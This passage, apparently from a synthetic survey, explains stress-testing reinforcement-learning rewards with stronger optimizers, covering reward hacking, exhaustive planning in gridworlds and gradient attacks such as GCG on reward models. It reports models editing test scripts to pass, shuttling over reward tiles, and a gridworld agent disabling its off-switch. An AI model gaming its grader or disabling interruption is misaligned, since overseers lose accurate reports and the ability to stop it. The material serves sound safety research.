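# Stress-testing reward functions with optimizers stronger than the policy being trained

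## What it means to test a reward with a stronger optimizer

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The scoring rule is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure, so a system can find ways to score well that its designers did not intend. Stress-testing a reward means looking for those ways before the main training run, using a search method stronger than the system that will train on that reward. These methods range from programs that solve a small environment exactly to language-model agents told to cheat.

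The policy is the system being trained. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines it as a mapping from everything an agent has seen and done so far to a probability for each possible next action. For a language model, that history is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the next action is the next piece of text. The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. The true reward is what the designers want, and experimenters measure it with a hidden or more reliable check.

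*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot whose designer wants a clean house with everything where it belongs, but whose reward rises as visible clutter falls. The robot can earn that reward by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Hiding the clutter is an exploit, meaning an output or course of action that raises the proxy reward without doing the intended task. A policy that uses exploits is reward hacking, whether or not anyone told it to look for them.

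Experiments need a case where both the proxy reward and the true reward take little compute. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the separate file containing the test script. The proxy reward is 1 if the script outputs a pass. The true reward is 1 only if the model's expression solves the original puzzle. A run that scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward counts as hacking.

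Proxy rewards come from three kinds of grader that fail in different ways. A reward model is a neural network trained on human or machine preferences to score outputs, and its scores can be badly wrong on outputs unlike its training data. A verifier is a program or test suite that decides whether a task was done, so its faults are software bugs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, showed that a developer can measure such bugs before training by generating wrong answers and calculating the false-positive rate, the share that the verifier accepts. Ray's deliberately buggy math checker, which looked for the right number anywhere in a response, accepted 83% of the wrong answers. A judge is a language model that grades another model's output, often against a reference answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, audited several judges and found one that accepted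 a single punctuation mark as the correct solution to 63% of math problems.

### One step of on-policy training

On-policy reinforcement learning trains a policy only on outputs it has just sampled. At each step, the policy answers a batch of prompts, a grader scores the answers, and a weight update makes the better-scoring answers more probable and the worse-scoring ones less probable. The next step samples from the updated policy, and training often continues for hundreds of steps.

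"Better-scoring" needs a baseline. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that many recent experiments on reward hacking use, the baseline comes from the policy's other answers to the same question. The policy writes a group of answers, the grader scores each one, and the method subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation:

advantage of answer *i* = (reward of *i* − group mean) / group standard deviation

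The advantage determines how strongly the update reinforces or discourages an answer. If the grader accepts one answer in a group of eight with pass-or-fail rewards, that answer has an advantage of about +2.5 and the other seven have about −0.35 each. If it accepts six, each accepted answer has only about +0.5. If it accepts all eight or none, the rewards are identical and the policy learns nothing from the group. An exploit that fools the grader on a hard question, where honest attempts mostly fail, is therefore reinforced much more strongly than the same exploit on an easy one. Lyu and colleagues put the difference at about 2.6 times in their runs.

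GRPO values each answer only relative to the others sampled for the same prompt, so practitioners often use far more samples per prompt than with older methods, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

Many recipes also include a KL penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the same policy before reinforcement learning. If the reference model gives a certain answer once in a thousand tries and the trained policy gives it every time, the divergence is 6.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,000. The rarer an answer is under the reference model, the larger the penalty for adopting it, and exploits are often rare answers. Some recipes still omit the penalty. *Geometric-Mean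 Policy Optimization* (2025) leaves it out for simplicity and to save memory, and Lyu and colleagues also trained without it.

### Why a weak pilot run can look clean

The obvious way to check a reward, a pilot run (a short or small training run before the main one), misses any exploit the policy never samples. In the training step above, the grader scores only sampled outputs, so an unsampled exploit is never rewarded or reinforced, however highly the grader would have scored it.

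Lyu and colleagues measured how rarely a small policy produces known exploits. They defined 14 types of empty or manipulative answer that judges are known to accept, then sampled 174,760 answers to math problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that had not been trained to cheat. Nineteen answers fell into any of the types. At 256 answers per training step, that is fewer than 0.03 exploits per step, even if the judge accepted every one. They then trained this policy for 300 steps against the most notorious judge in their set, which had accepted a lone punctuation mark. Hacking did not become common, and only five of the run's 76,800 answers belonged to the 14 types.

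A developer who had seen only that run would have approved the judge. Yet when the same researchers first fine-tuned the policy on examples that included the bad answers, all three training runs against this judge on hard problems ended in hacking. The fine-tuning was heavy-handed, with bad answers replacing about a quarter of the examples. But the main run usually has a larger policy, which might well produce exploits unprompted far more often than this one did.

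*Countdown-Code* gives a less artificial example. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models directly on the hackable reward, and six of them got better at the puzzle without learning to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the clean models on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, a common step before reinforcement learning. The stronger model had sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer, and the data filter kept any solution that passed the test script, so about 1.2% of the examples were cheats. After reinforcement learning on the same reward as before, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems, while Llama3.1-8B still did not cheat. A pilot with any of the six clean models would have passed this reward, even though a small change earlier in training could lead to cheating on nearly every problem.

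The training recipe can also hide an exploit. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 coding runs and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers hack. Policies that hacked more at the start did not always reach onset sooner, and drawing more samples per prompt made onset come earlier. A pilot run that draws few samples per prompt may therefore end before onset. Finding an exploit takes exploration even without weight updates. In *Wordle* games with a hidden solution that the models could access, the models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) often needed several games to discover the shortcut, but once they had used it they almost always used it again.

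### Where the idea came from

The remedy is to search with a stronger optimizer than the policy. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the usual setup pits a potentially powerful agent against a static reward function that cannot respond to attempts to game it. Under the heading "Adversarial Reward Functions", they proposed making the reward function an agent too, one that searches for situations the learning system rates highly but a human would rate low. They added that this checking agent has to be more powerful than the agent it checks "in a somewhat subtle sense", which they did not explain.

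Two years later, Leike and colleagues reversed the proposal by making the strong agent the attacker. They suggested training agents explicitly to find weaknesses in a reward model, then having a user review the failures and add them to the reward model's training data. In earlier Atari experiments that they reproduce, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a fresh agent against it. The agent's score under the reward model climbed while its actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues worried that the extra labels might push the data requirements beyond what was practical. Later work has built such attackers for language models, including the adversarial policy of *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) and the "Hacker" of *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026).

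### Ways to be stronger

An optimizer here is any procedure that searches for outputs or actions with a high proxy reward. It can outperform the policy in several ways that are not interchangeable.

Solving for the best policy exactly removes the need for learning, so the result doesn't depend on lucky exploration. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) did this in environments with at most a few hundred states. They used value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states it leads to until they settle, then picks the best actions. Language has far too many possible outputs for this, except when answers are very short. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word and scored every token in the vocabulary as the answer. For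 the Gemma models that meant about 256,000 tokens, where a policy would sample only a handful.

An attacker who has the weights of a neural network grader can use gradients to find the change to the text that would raise the score most. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) attacked process reward models this way, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. On the weakest model, 100 optimized tokens raised the average score of flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. The attack is less realistic because the strings it finds do not read like natural text. A policy in training, by contrast, has no gradients through the grader and learns only from the scores.

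Access to the verifier's source code gives an optimizer a different kind of advantage. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe a GPU-programming task whose score was the reference program's running time divided by the submission's. Attackers who could read the verifier's code twice inflated the score by slowing the reference program instead of speeding up their own. Attackers without the code never found this trick in 49 attempts. Reading the code shortened the search for a trick that a policy without access to it could, in principle, also find.

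The number of attempts matters a lot when many answers can exploit a flaw. Ray let a simple search draw answers from a fixed pool of templates and query the buggy math verifier. The search found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all 100. The pool was deliberately rich in bad answers, so these figures are better evidence of the verifier's weakness than of how quickly a real policy would find an exploit.

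Giving the attacker more capacity makes it resemble a future version of the policy. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) defines optimization power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, and varies it through network size, training steps, action resolution and observation quality. In one highway experiment, the reward was high average speed, although the designers wanted short commutes. Small networks learned to merge a car into traffic, but larger ones learned to park it on the ramp, which kept the other cars moving.

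The last method, which takes the least effort, is to instruct a capable model to find shortcuts. Such a model may be able to cheat but seldom do so unprompted, and the instruction makes it try. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that agents given such an instruction found hacks in 22% of 1,860 benchmark tasks.

### Existence, reach and harm

A successful attack proves that an exploit exists, but it doesn't establish whether training will reach the exploit or how much harm it would do. Much confusion about stress tests comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

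In theory, a proxy reward can almost always be exploited. A proxy is unhackable if a gain in proxy reward never comes with a loss of true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues: if the set of available policies includes every small variation around some policy, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones and ones that rank policies exactly as the true reward does. If the set of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. Neural networks look more like the first case because their weights are continuously adjustable. A stress test goes beyond showing that an exploit exists by finding a specific one that someone can inspect and perhaps fix.

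Failing to find an exploit proves much less than finding one. Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to try to raise a Qwen process reward model's scores on flawed solutions, but the average score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. Ordinary policy training against the same model still found a weakness, and the policy learned to avoid errors by writing minimal text with little substance. The gradient search had more access to the reward model but was the weaker optimizer here, which may be part of the subtlety that the 2016 proposal left unexplained.

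An exploit is reachable if on-policy training can find it within its budget, which depends on the policy as well as the grader. The judge could be fooled by the punctuation mark throughout, but a policy that almost never wrote the mark could not reach that exploit. Lyu and colleagues define exposure as the probability that the policy produces an exploit unprompted (its propensity) multiplied by the grader's false-positive rate.

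Optimizing a flawed reward can do nearly total harm. In the small GRPO runs of *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Each run sampled only 320 answers, though the starting policy was already cheating more than half the time. Other flawed rewards do little damage. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine misspecified rewards produced no drop in true reward. Karwowski and colleagues could optimize their proxies all the way to the maximum, and the true reward ended below its earlier peak in 19.3% of their experiments.

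## Exhaustive planning in small environments

When an environment is small enough to write down completely, a program can compute the best possible policy for a reward without training anything. It can also list every exploit in that environment, so an empty list proves that there are none, which a search that only samples behavior can't prove.

An environment is usually described as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for taking each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The process either stops after a fixed number of steps or runs forever with a discount factor γ below 1, in which case a reward collected after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ.

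### The sweeping robot

A robot looks after one floor, which is either dusty or clean and starts dusty. The robot acts four times, choosing each time to sweep, dump or idle. Sweeping cleans a dusty floor, dumping makes a clean floor dusty, and in every other case the floor stays as it was. The designer wants a clean floor, so the true reward is the number of steps after which the floor is clean. The proxy reward gives 1 for each sweep that turns a dusty floor clean.

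The environment is deterministic, so a policy is equivalent to a plan, meaning a fixed sequence of four actions, and there are 3⁴ = 81 possible plans. The intended plan, which is to sweep once and then idle, earns a proxy reward of 1 and the maximum true reward of 4.

The most direct method is plan enumeration, which runs all 81 plans and records both rewards for each. This table counts the plans that end with each pair of scores.

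| Proxy reward | True 0 | True 1 | True 2 | True 3 | True 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The maximum proxy reward is 2, because three successful sweeps would take at least five steps and a plan has only four. Nine plans reach this maximum, and in all of them the robot sweeps, dumps dust back on the floor and sweeps again. Sweep, dump, sweep, idle has a true reward of 3, while sweep, dump, idle, sweep has 2. All nine score higher than the honest plan on the proxy and lower on the true reward, and no other plan does both.

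Designers who don't know the best honest plan can instead compare every pair of plans and keep the pairs in which one plan has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward. Here 132 of the 3,240 pairs qualify, and in each of them one plan has two successful sweeps and the other has one.

A casual check would not reveal the flaw in this proxy. In the table, average true reward rises with the proxy score, from 0 to 2.1 to 2.4, so the proxy looks like a decent measure of cleanliness on randomly chosen plans. It fails only at the top scores, which are the ones an optimizer reaches.

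A designer can use the list to patch the proxy, then enumerate the plans again. Suppose the proxy now also subtracts 1 for every dump that soils a clean floor. A sweep and a dump cancel out, so a plan scores 1 if the floor ends clean and 0 if it ends dusty. Dumping dust to sweep it up again no longer raises the score, but 40 plans tie for the top score. One of them idles for three steps and sweeps on the last, for a true reward of 1. It outscores sweep, idle, idle, dump, which keeps the floor clean for three steps. The second enumeration shows the designer that the patch closed one exploit but left another.

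### Planning without listing every plan

Enumeration becomes hopeless as plans get longer, since a 100-step version of the floor has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ plans. Value iteration avoids this by working backward from the end. Let V(s, k) be the most proxy reward the robot can still collect from state s with k steps left. With no steps left it is 0, and otherwise

V(s, k) = the highest value, over all actions, of (reward now + V(next state, k − 1))

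| Steps left | Dusty floor | Clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (sweep) | 0 (any action) |
| 2 | 1 (any action) | 1 (dump) |
| 3 | 2 (sweep) | 1 (any action) |
| 4 | 2 (any action) | 2 (dump) |

The exploit appears in the second row of the table. With two steps left, a clean floor is worth 1, but only if the robot dumps dust on it first. Filling in the whole table takes 24 small calculations, and the 100-step version would take 600.

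Planners usually return a single best plan, but this floor has nine, and the true reward of the one returned depends on how the program breaks ties. Following every tied action forward from the start recovers all nine. A second backward pass over only the tied actions, using the true reward, gives the lowest true reward among them, which is 2.

A third method handles endless processes and policies that act at random. It works with visit frequencies: η(s, a) is the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Karwowski and colleagues set out the search for the best policy as a linear program, meaning the maximization of a weighted sum under linear constraints:

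maximize Σ R(s, a) η(s, a) over all states and actions

subject to Σₐ η(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) η(s, a) for every state s′, and η(s, a) ≥ 0

Here R is the reward, P gives the probabilities of the next state, and μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The constraint requires visits to a state to equal starts in that state plus discounted transitions into it.

If the sweeping task never ends and γ = 0.9, the linear program's solution is to alternate sweeping and dumping, which earns 5.26 in both proxy and true reward. The honest robot earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 10. Because the program is linear, a designer can also fix the proxy reward as a constraint and minimize the true reward. Policies that match the honest robot's proxy reward of 1 have true rewards anywhere from 1 to 10.

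### When a proxy cannot be hacked

The pairwise comparison of plans is close to the formal definition of hackability in Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's expected total under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

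J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy raises the value under one while lowering it under the other. This is always true of equivalent functions, which rank all policies identically, and of any pair in which one function is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

The first theorem, that these are the only cases when the set includes every slight variation of some policy, holds because totals are linear in visit frequencies. Each reward function therefore divides the space of policies into flat, parallel layers of equal value. If the layers of two functions tilt differently, some small change in policy raises one total and lowers the other. The theorem still applies when the set is limited to policies that score nearly the maximum, or to nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still include such variations.

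An example from Skalse and colleagues helps explain the second theorem, that a finite set always allows a useful unhackable proxy. A robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

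Even the good proxy can rank a worse policy higher when policies can be random. A robot that cleans the attic with probability one half and does nothing else scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward.

The second theorem needed a small correction. Skalse and colleagues required only two policies with different visit frequencies. But with exactly two policies, a reward function can only rank one first, rank the other first or tie them, so a non-trivial proxy either agrees with the true reward completely or reverses it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the same thing happens whenever all the policies' visit frequencies lie on one line. It adds the condition that they must not, which excludes only degenerate cases.

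The first theorem is of limited use for stress testing because it counts harmless proxies as hackable along with dangerous ones. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest ignoring reversals below some size and weighting the rest by how likely optimization is to encounter them. In a small environment, a planner can already measure how large each reversal is, and the yes-or-no definition leaves out that size.

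### Why true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues use the same geometry to explain why optimizing a proxy often helps at first and then hurts. Each policy's visit frequencies define a point, and together these points fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's total reward measures how far its point lies in that direction.

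Training starts somewhere inside the solid and moves straight in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path hits a face and continues along it in whichever allowed direction gains the most proxy reward. Moving in that direction may lower the true reward. As the path hits more faces, the proxy reward gained per unit of distance provably never increases, so later stretches of training are the most likely to lower the true reward.

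This account yields a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designer is confident that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The rule stops training when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector, which happens when the angle between the path and the proxy exceeds 90° − θ. Continuing past that point would lower some reward function within θ of the proxy, and that function might be the true reward.

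In their experiments the rule prevented every drop in true reward, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type of environment. The rule also depends on θ, and its guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates this angle. The endless floor is a hard case because the angle between its proxy and its true reward is about 85 degrees, so the path can bend by only 5 degrees before training has to stop.

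The study's measure of a drop in true reward is lenient because it compares the final policy with the best one along the path, not the best one available. Suppose the robot on the endless floor starts with random actions and gradually shifts toward those with higher long-run proxy value, one of the study's two ways of applying pressure. Its true reward rises from 4.8 to 5.3, then falls by about 0.05. The measured drop is tiny, even though an honest robot earns 10. The share of experiments with a drop, 19.3%, is therefore a poor measure of how often a flawed proxy leads to lower true reward than the designer could have had.

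An alternative to stopping is to train for the worst case. Karwowski and colleagues derive an objective that maximizes the lowest reward over all reward functions within θ of the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) similarly trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

### Gridworlds as a test bed

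*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) made small environments of this kind a standard test bed. The suite has nine environments, none larger than 10 by 10 cells. Each has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that captures what the designers want. In five of the nine, the two differ, with the visible reward serving as the proxy and the performance function as the true reward.

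In the boat race, an agent is meant to drive clockwise around a track. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 point per step. Shuttling back and forth over a single arrow earns exactly as much as completing laps, so a planner would report a tie between the exploit and the intended behavior. The paper attributes the loophole to the reward not being potential-based. A potential-based reward depends only on the change in some quantity between one state and the next, so a loop back to the start earns nothing overall. The patched sweeping proxy has this form, which is why the rewards for its sweeps and dumps cancel.

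In the tomato environment, an agent earns reward for every plant that looks watered, and stepping into a bucket makes all of them look watered. A2C and Rainbow, two learning algorithms trained for a million steps each, both learned to use the bucket. They also learned to shuttle back and forth in the boat race.

In the off-switch environment, the agent may be stopped halfway to its goal, and the reward-maximizing policy takes a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not, as earlier theory about Rainbow's learning rule had predicted. An exact planner would have correctly identified pressing the button as the best policy, but it could not have shown which algorithm would learn to do so.

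*AI Safety Gridworlds* warns that a test suite can show that a problem is present but not that it is absent. Exhaustive planning partly avoids this limitation because it covers every policy in a given environment, but its results prove nothing about other environments.

### Environments too large to write down

A house with 30 independent floors, each dusty or clean, has 2³⁰ states, or more than a billion, and value iteration needs an entry for each. Listing every deterministic policy is even less practical, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. For this reason, Karwowski and colleagues could not compute their stopping rule exactly and approximated it.

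*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) has taken exact tables further than any other work in this literature. Its dataset, BRIDGE, covers 155 environments, including 67 Atari games and 55 levels from the Procgen video games. The researchers wrote a program that visited every reachable state in each environment, and some environments had more than 100 million states. Episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps, and the researchers shortened some to keep the number of states manageable.

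BRIDGE comes closest to exhaustive planning on rewards that researchers use in practice, but its purpose was to explain when learning succeeds. Its tables hold only the game's own score, so finding exploits in them would require a second score that measures whether the player does what it is supposed to do.

Exhaustive search is even less feasible for language. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ three-token answers, so exhaustive searches against reward models have mostly tried single tokens.

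### Exploits outside the model

Dharna and colleagues distinguish two overlapping kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the agent follows a flawed scoring rule. In the second, it exploits a bug or gap in the environment. Exhaustive planning reliably finds flaws of the first kind. It finds a bug only if the transition rule already includes it, so it would miss the glitches that evolutionary searches have found in physics simulators.

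A planner can only find exploits that the designer has made possible in the environment. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a 5-by-5 grid with four pieces of dirt, a bin and a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. Osei scored two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The one that hid the dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor's proxy reward and the one that delivered it averaged 23.9, but their true rewards were 0 and 3.6. A neural network trained only on the proxy learned to use the rug and delivered nothing. A planner would have found the same exploit, because Osei had included a cover action. The sweeping robot's four-step floor has no rug, so searching all 81 of its plans cannot reveal that hiding dust would raise the reward.

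Knowing every way an episode can end let Osei measure the cheating exactly. Each piece of dirt that the sensor stops seeing has been delivered, covered, or picked up but not delivered. The proxy gain minus the true reward therefore equals the number of pieces covered or still held by the robot. Penalizing that number stopped the covering, but the retrained robot delivered only two pieces and ended the episode holding a third, which the sensor counted as clean.

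The transition rule may also be slightly wrong, especially if it was learned from data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart of the first hackability theorem for transition models. On a rich set of policies, two transition models always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they agree on every comparison or one of them gives all policies the same value. The best plan in the model can therefore be a poor one in reality.

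The size of such reversals has a limit, however. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the model's next-state probabilities are off by at most δ (in total variation distance) for any action. Then the two models never disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε on both sides, as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the model is off by 1% and the designer tolerates a reversal of one step's maximum reward, the planning horizon H is 11 steps. Even small model errors therefore limit this guarantee to short plans.

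### Optima that learners miss

The best policy in each BRIDGE environment is known exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues could check how often ordinary training finds it. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, failed to find it within 5 million steps in 60 of the 155 environments. The highest-reward exploit a planner finds may therefore never show up in training.

In 104 of the environments in the same tables, the action that is best if the agent acts randomly afterward is also the best action overall. PPO found the optimum in 80 of these but in only 15 of the other 51, which suggests that such optima are easier to reach. The sweeping exploit has this property. Suppose the robot on the four-step floor has just made its first sweep and will act randomly after its next move. Dumping leads to 0.56 further successful sweeps on average, and idling to 0.11. A learner that starts from random behavior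 would therefore get a clear signal to dump.

Language models start training with strong habits, which can steer them toward one optimum and hide another. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rendered the 2017 gridworlds as text and trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on them with GRPO. In the boat race, models of every size settled on moving back and forth over one arrow. The two largest earned a reward of about 22, with hidden performance near 0. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task and earned 24, with hidden performance of 48. A planner would find the two strategies tied under the visible reward, but the smaller models never sampled the lap.

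Training can also go wrong even when the policy that maximizes the proxy reward is a good one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyzes a case where the policy initially produces a bad output more often than the best one. If the bad output's proxy score is above the policy's current average but below the best output's score, training can stall near the bad output. A planner that returns only the optimal policy would not reveal this problem, because the best output still has the highest proxy score.

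Çağatan and Zhao saw a similar result on an island map, where the visible and true rewards are identical. The agent should walk to a goal without touching the water, and it loses a point for each step. The models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, probably because they mistook it for the goal. Drowning ends the episode, so an agent that drowns early loses fewer points than one that wanders for a long time.

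## Searching token by token against reward models

It is practical for an attacker to score every possible answer with a reward model only when answers are about one token long. Tokens are the words, word pieces and symbols in a language model's fixed vocabulary. For longer answers, the attacker has to search, and the reward model's gradients can guide the search.

### Every one-token answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* ran the full scan on ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty of the public RewardBench leaderboard. The Llama 3 vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, half as many as Gemma's, and both include code fragments, emoji and runs of whitespace.

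The top answers to the question about the greatest thing ever mostly made sense. A small Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", along with "felicity" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012. A Llama-based model from the same developer put "freedom" first. Their lowest-scoring answers differed even more, with slurs and words for violence from the Gemma-based model and mostly broken code from the Llama-based one. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, probably because they appear often in the rejected answers of the training data.

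A question answered in one word leaves little room for cheating, so the scan reveals biases more than exploits. But a few tokens, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well both when the researchers asked for the greatest thing ever and when they asked for the worst. This points toward an exploit, because a policy could give such answers to almost any question. In eight of the ten models, scores on the "greatest" question also rose with how common a word is in English, although a reward model is supposed to judge quality, not frequency.

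Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced some of the disagreement to the language models that developers turn into reward models. On 27 positively worded variants of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked words about achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based ones ranked words about love and friendship higher. On 27 negatively worded variants, such as the one about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The language models showed the same split before any reward training, and it persisted when the researchers trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical preference data. If one reward model passes a stress test, that is therefore little evidence that another would, even one trained on the same data.

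### Greedy coordinate gradient

The standard way to search longer strings is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to find suffixes that get chatbots to comply with harmful requests. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, trace its ancestry to HotFlip, a 2018 method that used gradients to choose substitutions in the input of text classifiers. Against a reward model it works like this:

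1. Start from any string of the desired length, such as a row of x's, and score it.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the choice of token at each position. This gives a number g(i, v) for every position i and vocabulary entry v. Replacing the current token c with v should change the score by about g(i, v) − g(i, c).
3. For each position, list the swaps with the largest predicted gains, perhaps 256 of them, and draw a few hundred candidates at random from these lists. Each candidate changes one token.
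4. Run every candidate through the reward model to get its actual score. The gradient is accurate only for tiny changes, and swapping a whole token is a big one, so many of the predictions are wrong.
5. Keep the best candidate and return to step 2.

For a 20-token answer in Gemma's vocabulary, one gradient computation ranks about 5 million possible single-token swaps, and the reward model needs to score only a few hundred of them. But the search can get stuck, it never changes the length of the string, and its result depends on the starting string.

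The one-token study also adapted GCG to reward models and ran it on the small Gemma-based model. The best single words had scored about 4.5 on the "greatest" question. Three-token strings that set one such word among emphasis marks scored above 9, so the formatting added about as much to the score as the word itself. For longer answers, the search produced ungrammatical greeting-card prose with bursts of congratulation. One winning answer to the "worst thing ever" question included "This famous response WINS!" A search for the lowest scores returned strings of programming fragments.

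Melamed and colleagues studied the makeup of such strings, though they optimized prompts for language models, not answers for reward models. A few tokens, usually punctuation and nouns, had most of the effect, and the strings relied on tokens that are rare in the training data. A simple classifier using a few of the model's internal activations could tell optimized prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, so a developer may be able to filter out such strings.

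### Blending tokens, then forcing a choice

GCG moves from one real string to another. A different method lets each position hold a blend of tokens, optimizes the blend continuously, and gradually forces it to become a single token. Tiwari and colleagues used this method against process reward models, which score the steps of a solution.

They gave each of k added positions a probability for every token in the vocabulary and adjusted the probabilities by gradient ascent to maximize

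average over flawed solutions of R(solution + added tokens) − λ Σᵢ Hᵢ

where R is the reward model's score and Hᵢ is the entropy at position i, −Σ p ln p over the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and about 11.9 when 150,000 tokens share it equally. The weight λ began at 0.0001 and rose to 0.1 over 1,000 steps. Early on, the search could mix tokens almost freely, and by the end mixing was expensive enough that each position settled on one token.

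The settling matters. In a preliminary test, the researchers optimized one vector with no requirement that it match a real token, and it raised the scores of the smallest model substantially. No policy can write such a vector. One real token barely helped, and the attack needed many:

| Process reward model | Score before | With 1 token | With 50 | With 100 | New problems, before and with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
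| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

The tokens were optimized on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested on eight from the 2025 contest. Sixteen solutions is a small sample, but the effect on the smallest model was very large and carried over to the 2025 problems, which the search had not used. The highest-scoring strings were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "therefore". Nearby strings also scored well, so an attacker would not need to find one exact sequence.

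The Qwen model's resistance may come from how it combines its step scores. The Skywork models use the score of the last step, which a good suffix can raise. The Qwen model is trained to find the first mistake, so its overall score is its lowest step score, and the flawed step is still there whatever the attacker adds. For the same reason, the researchers had to insert the tokens before the solution instead of after it.

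### When a KL penalty is no protection

An exploit with a modest score matters only if the policy uses it often, but one with an enormous score could matter even if the policy uses it very rarely. A KL penalty only weakly discourages such rare behavior. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this becomes a problem.

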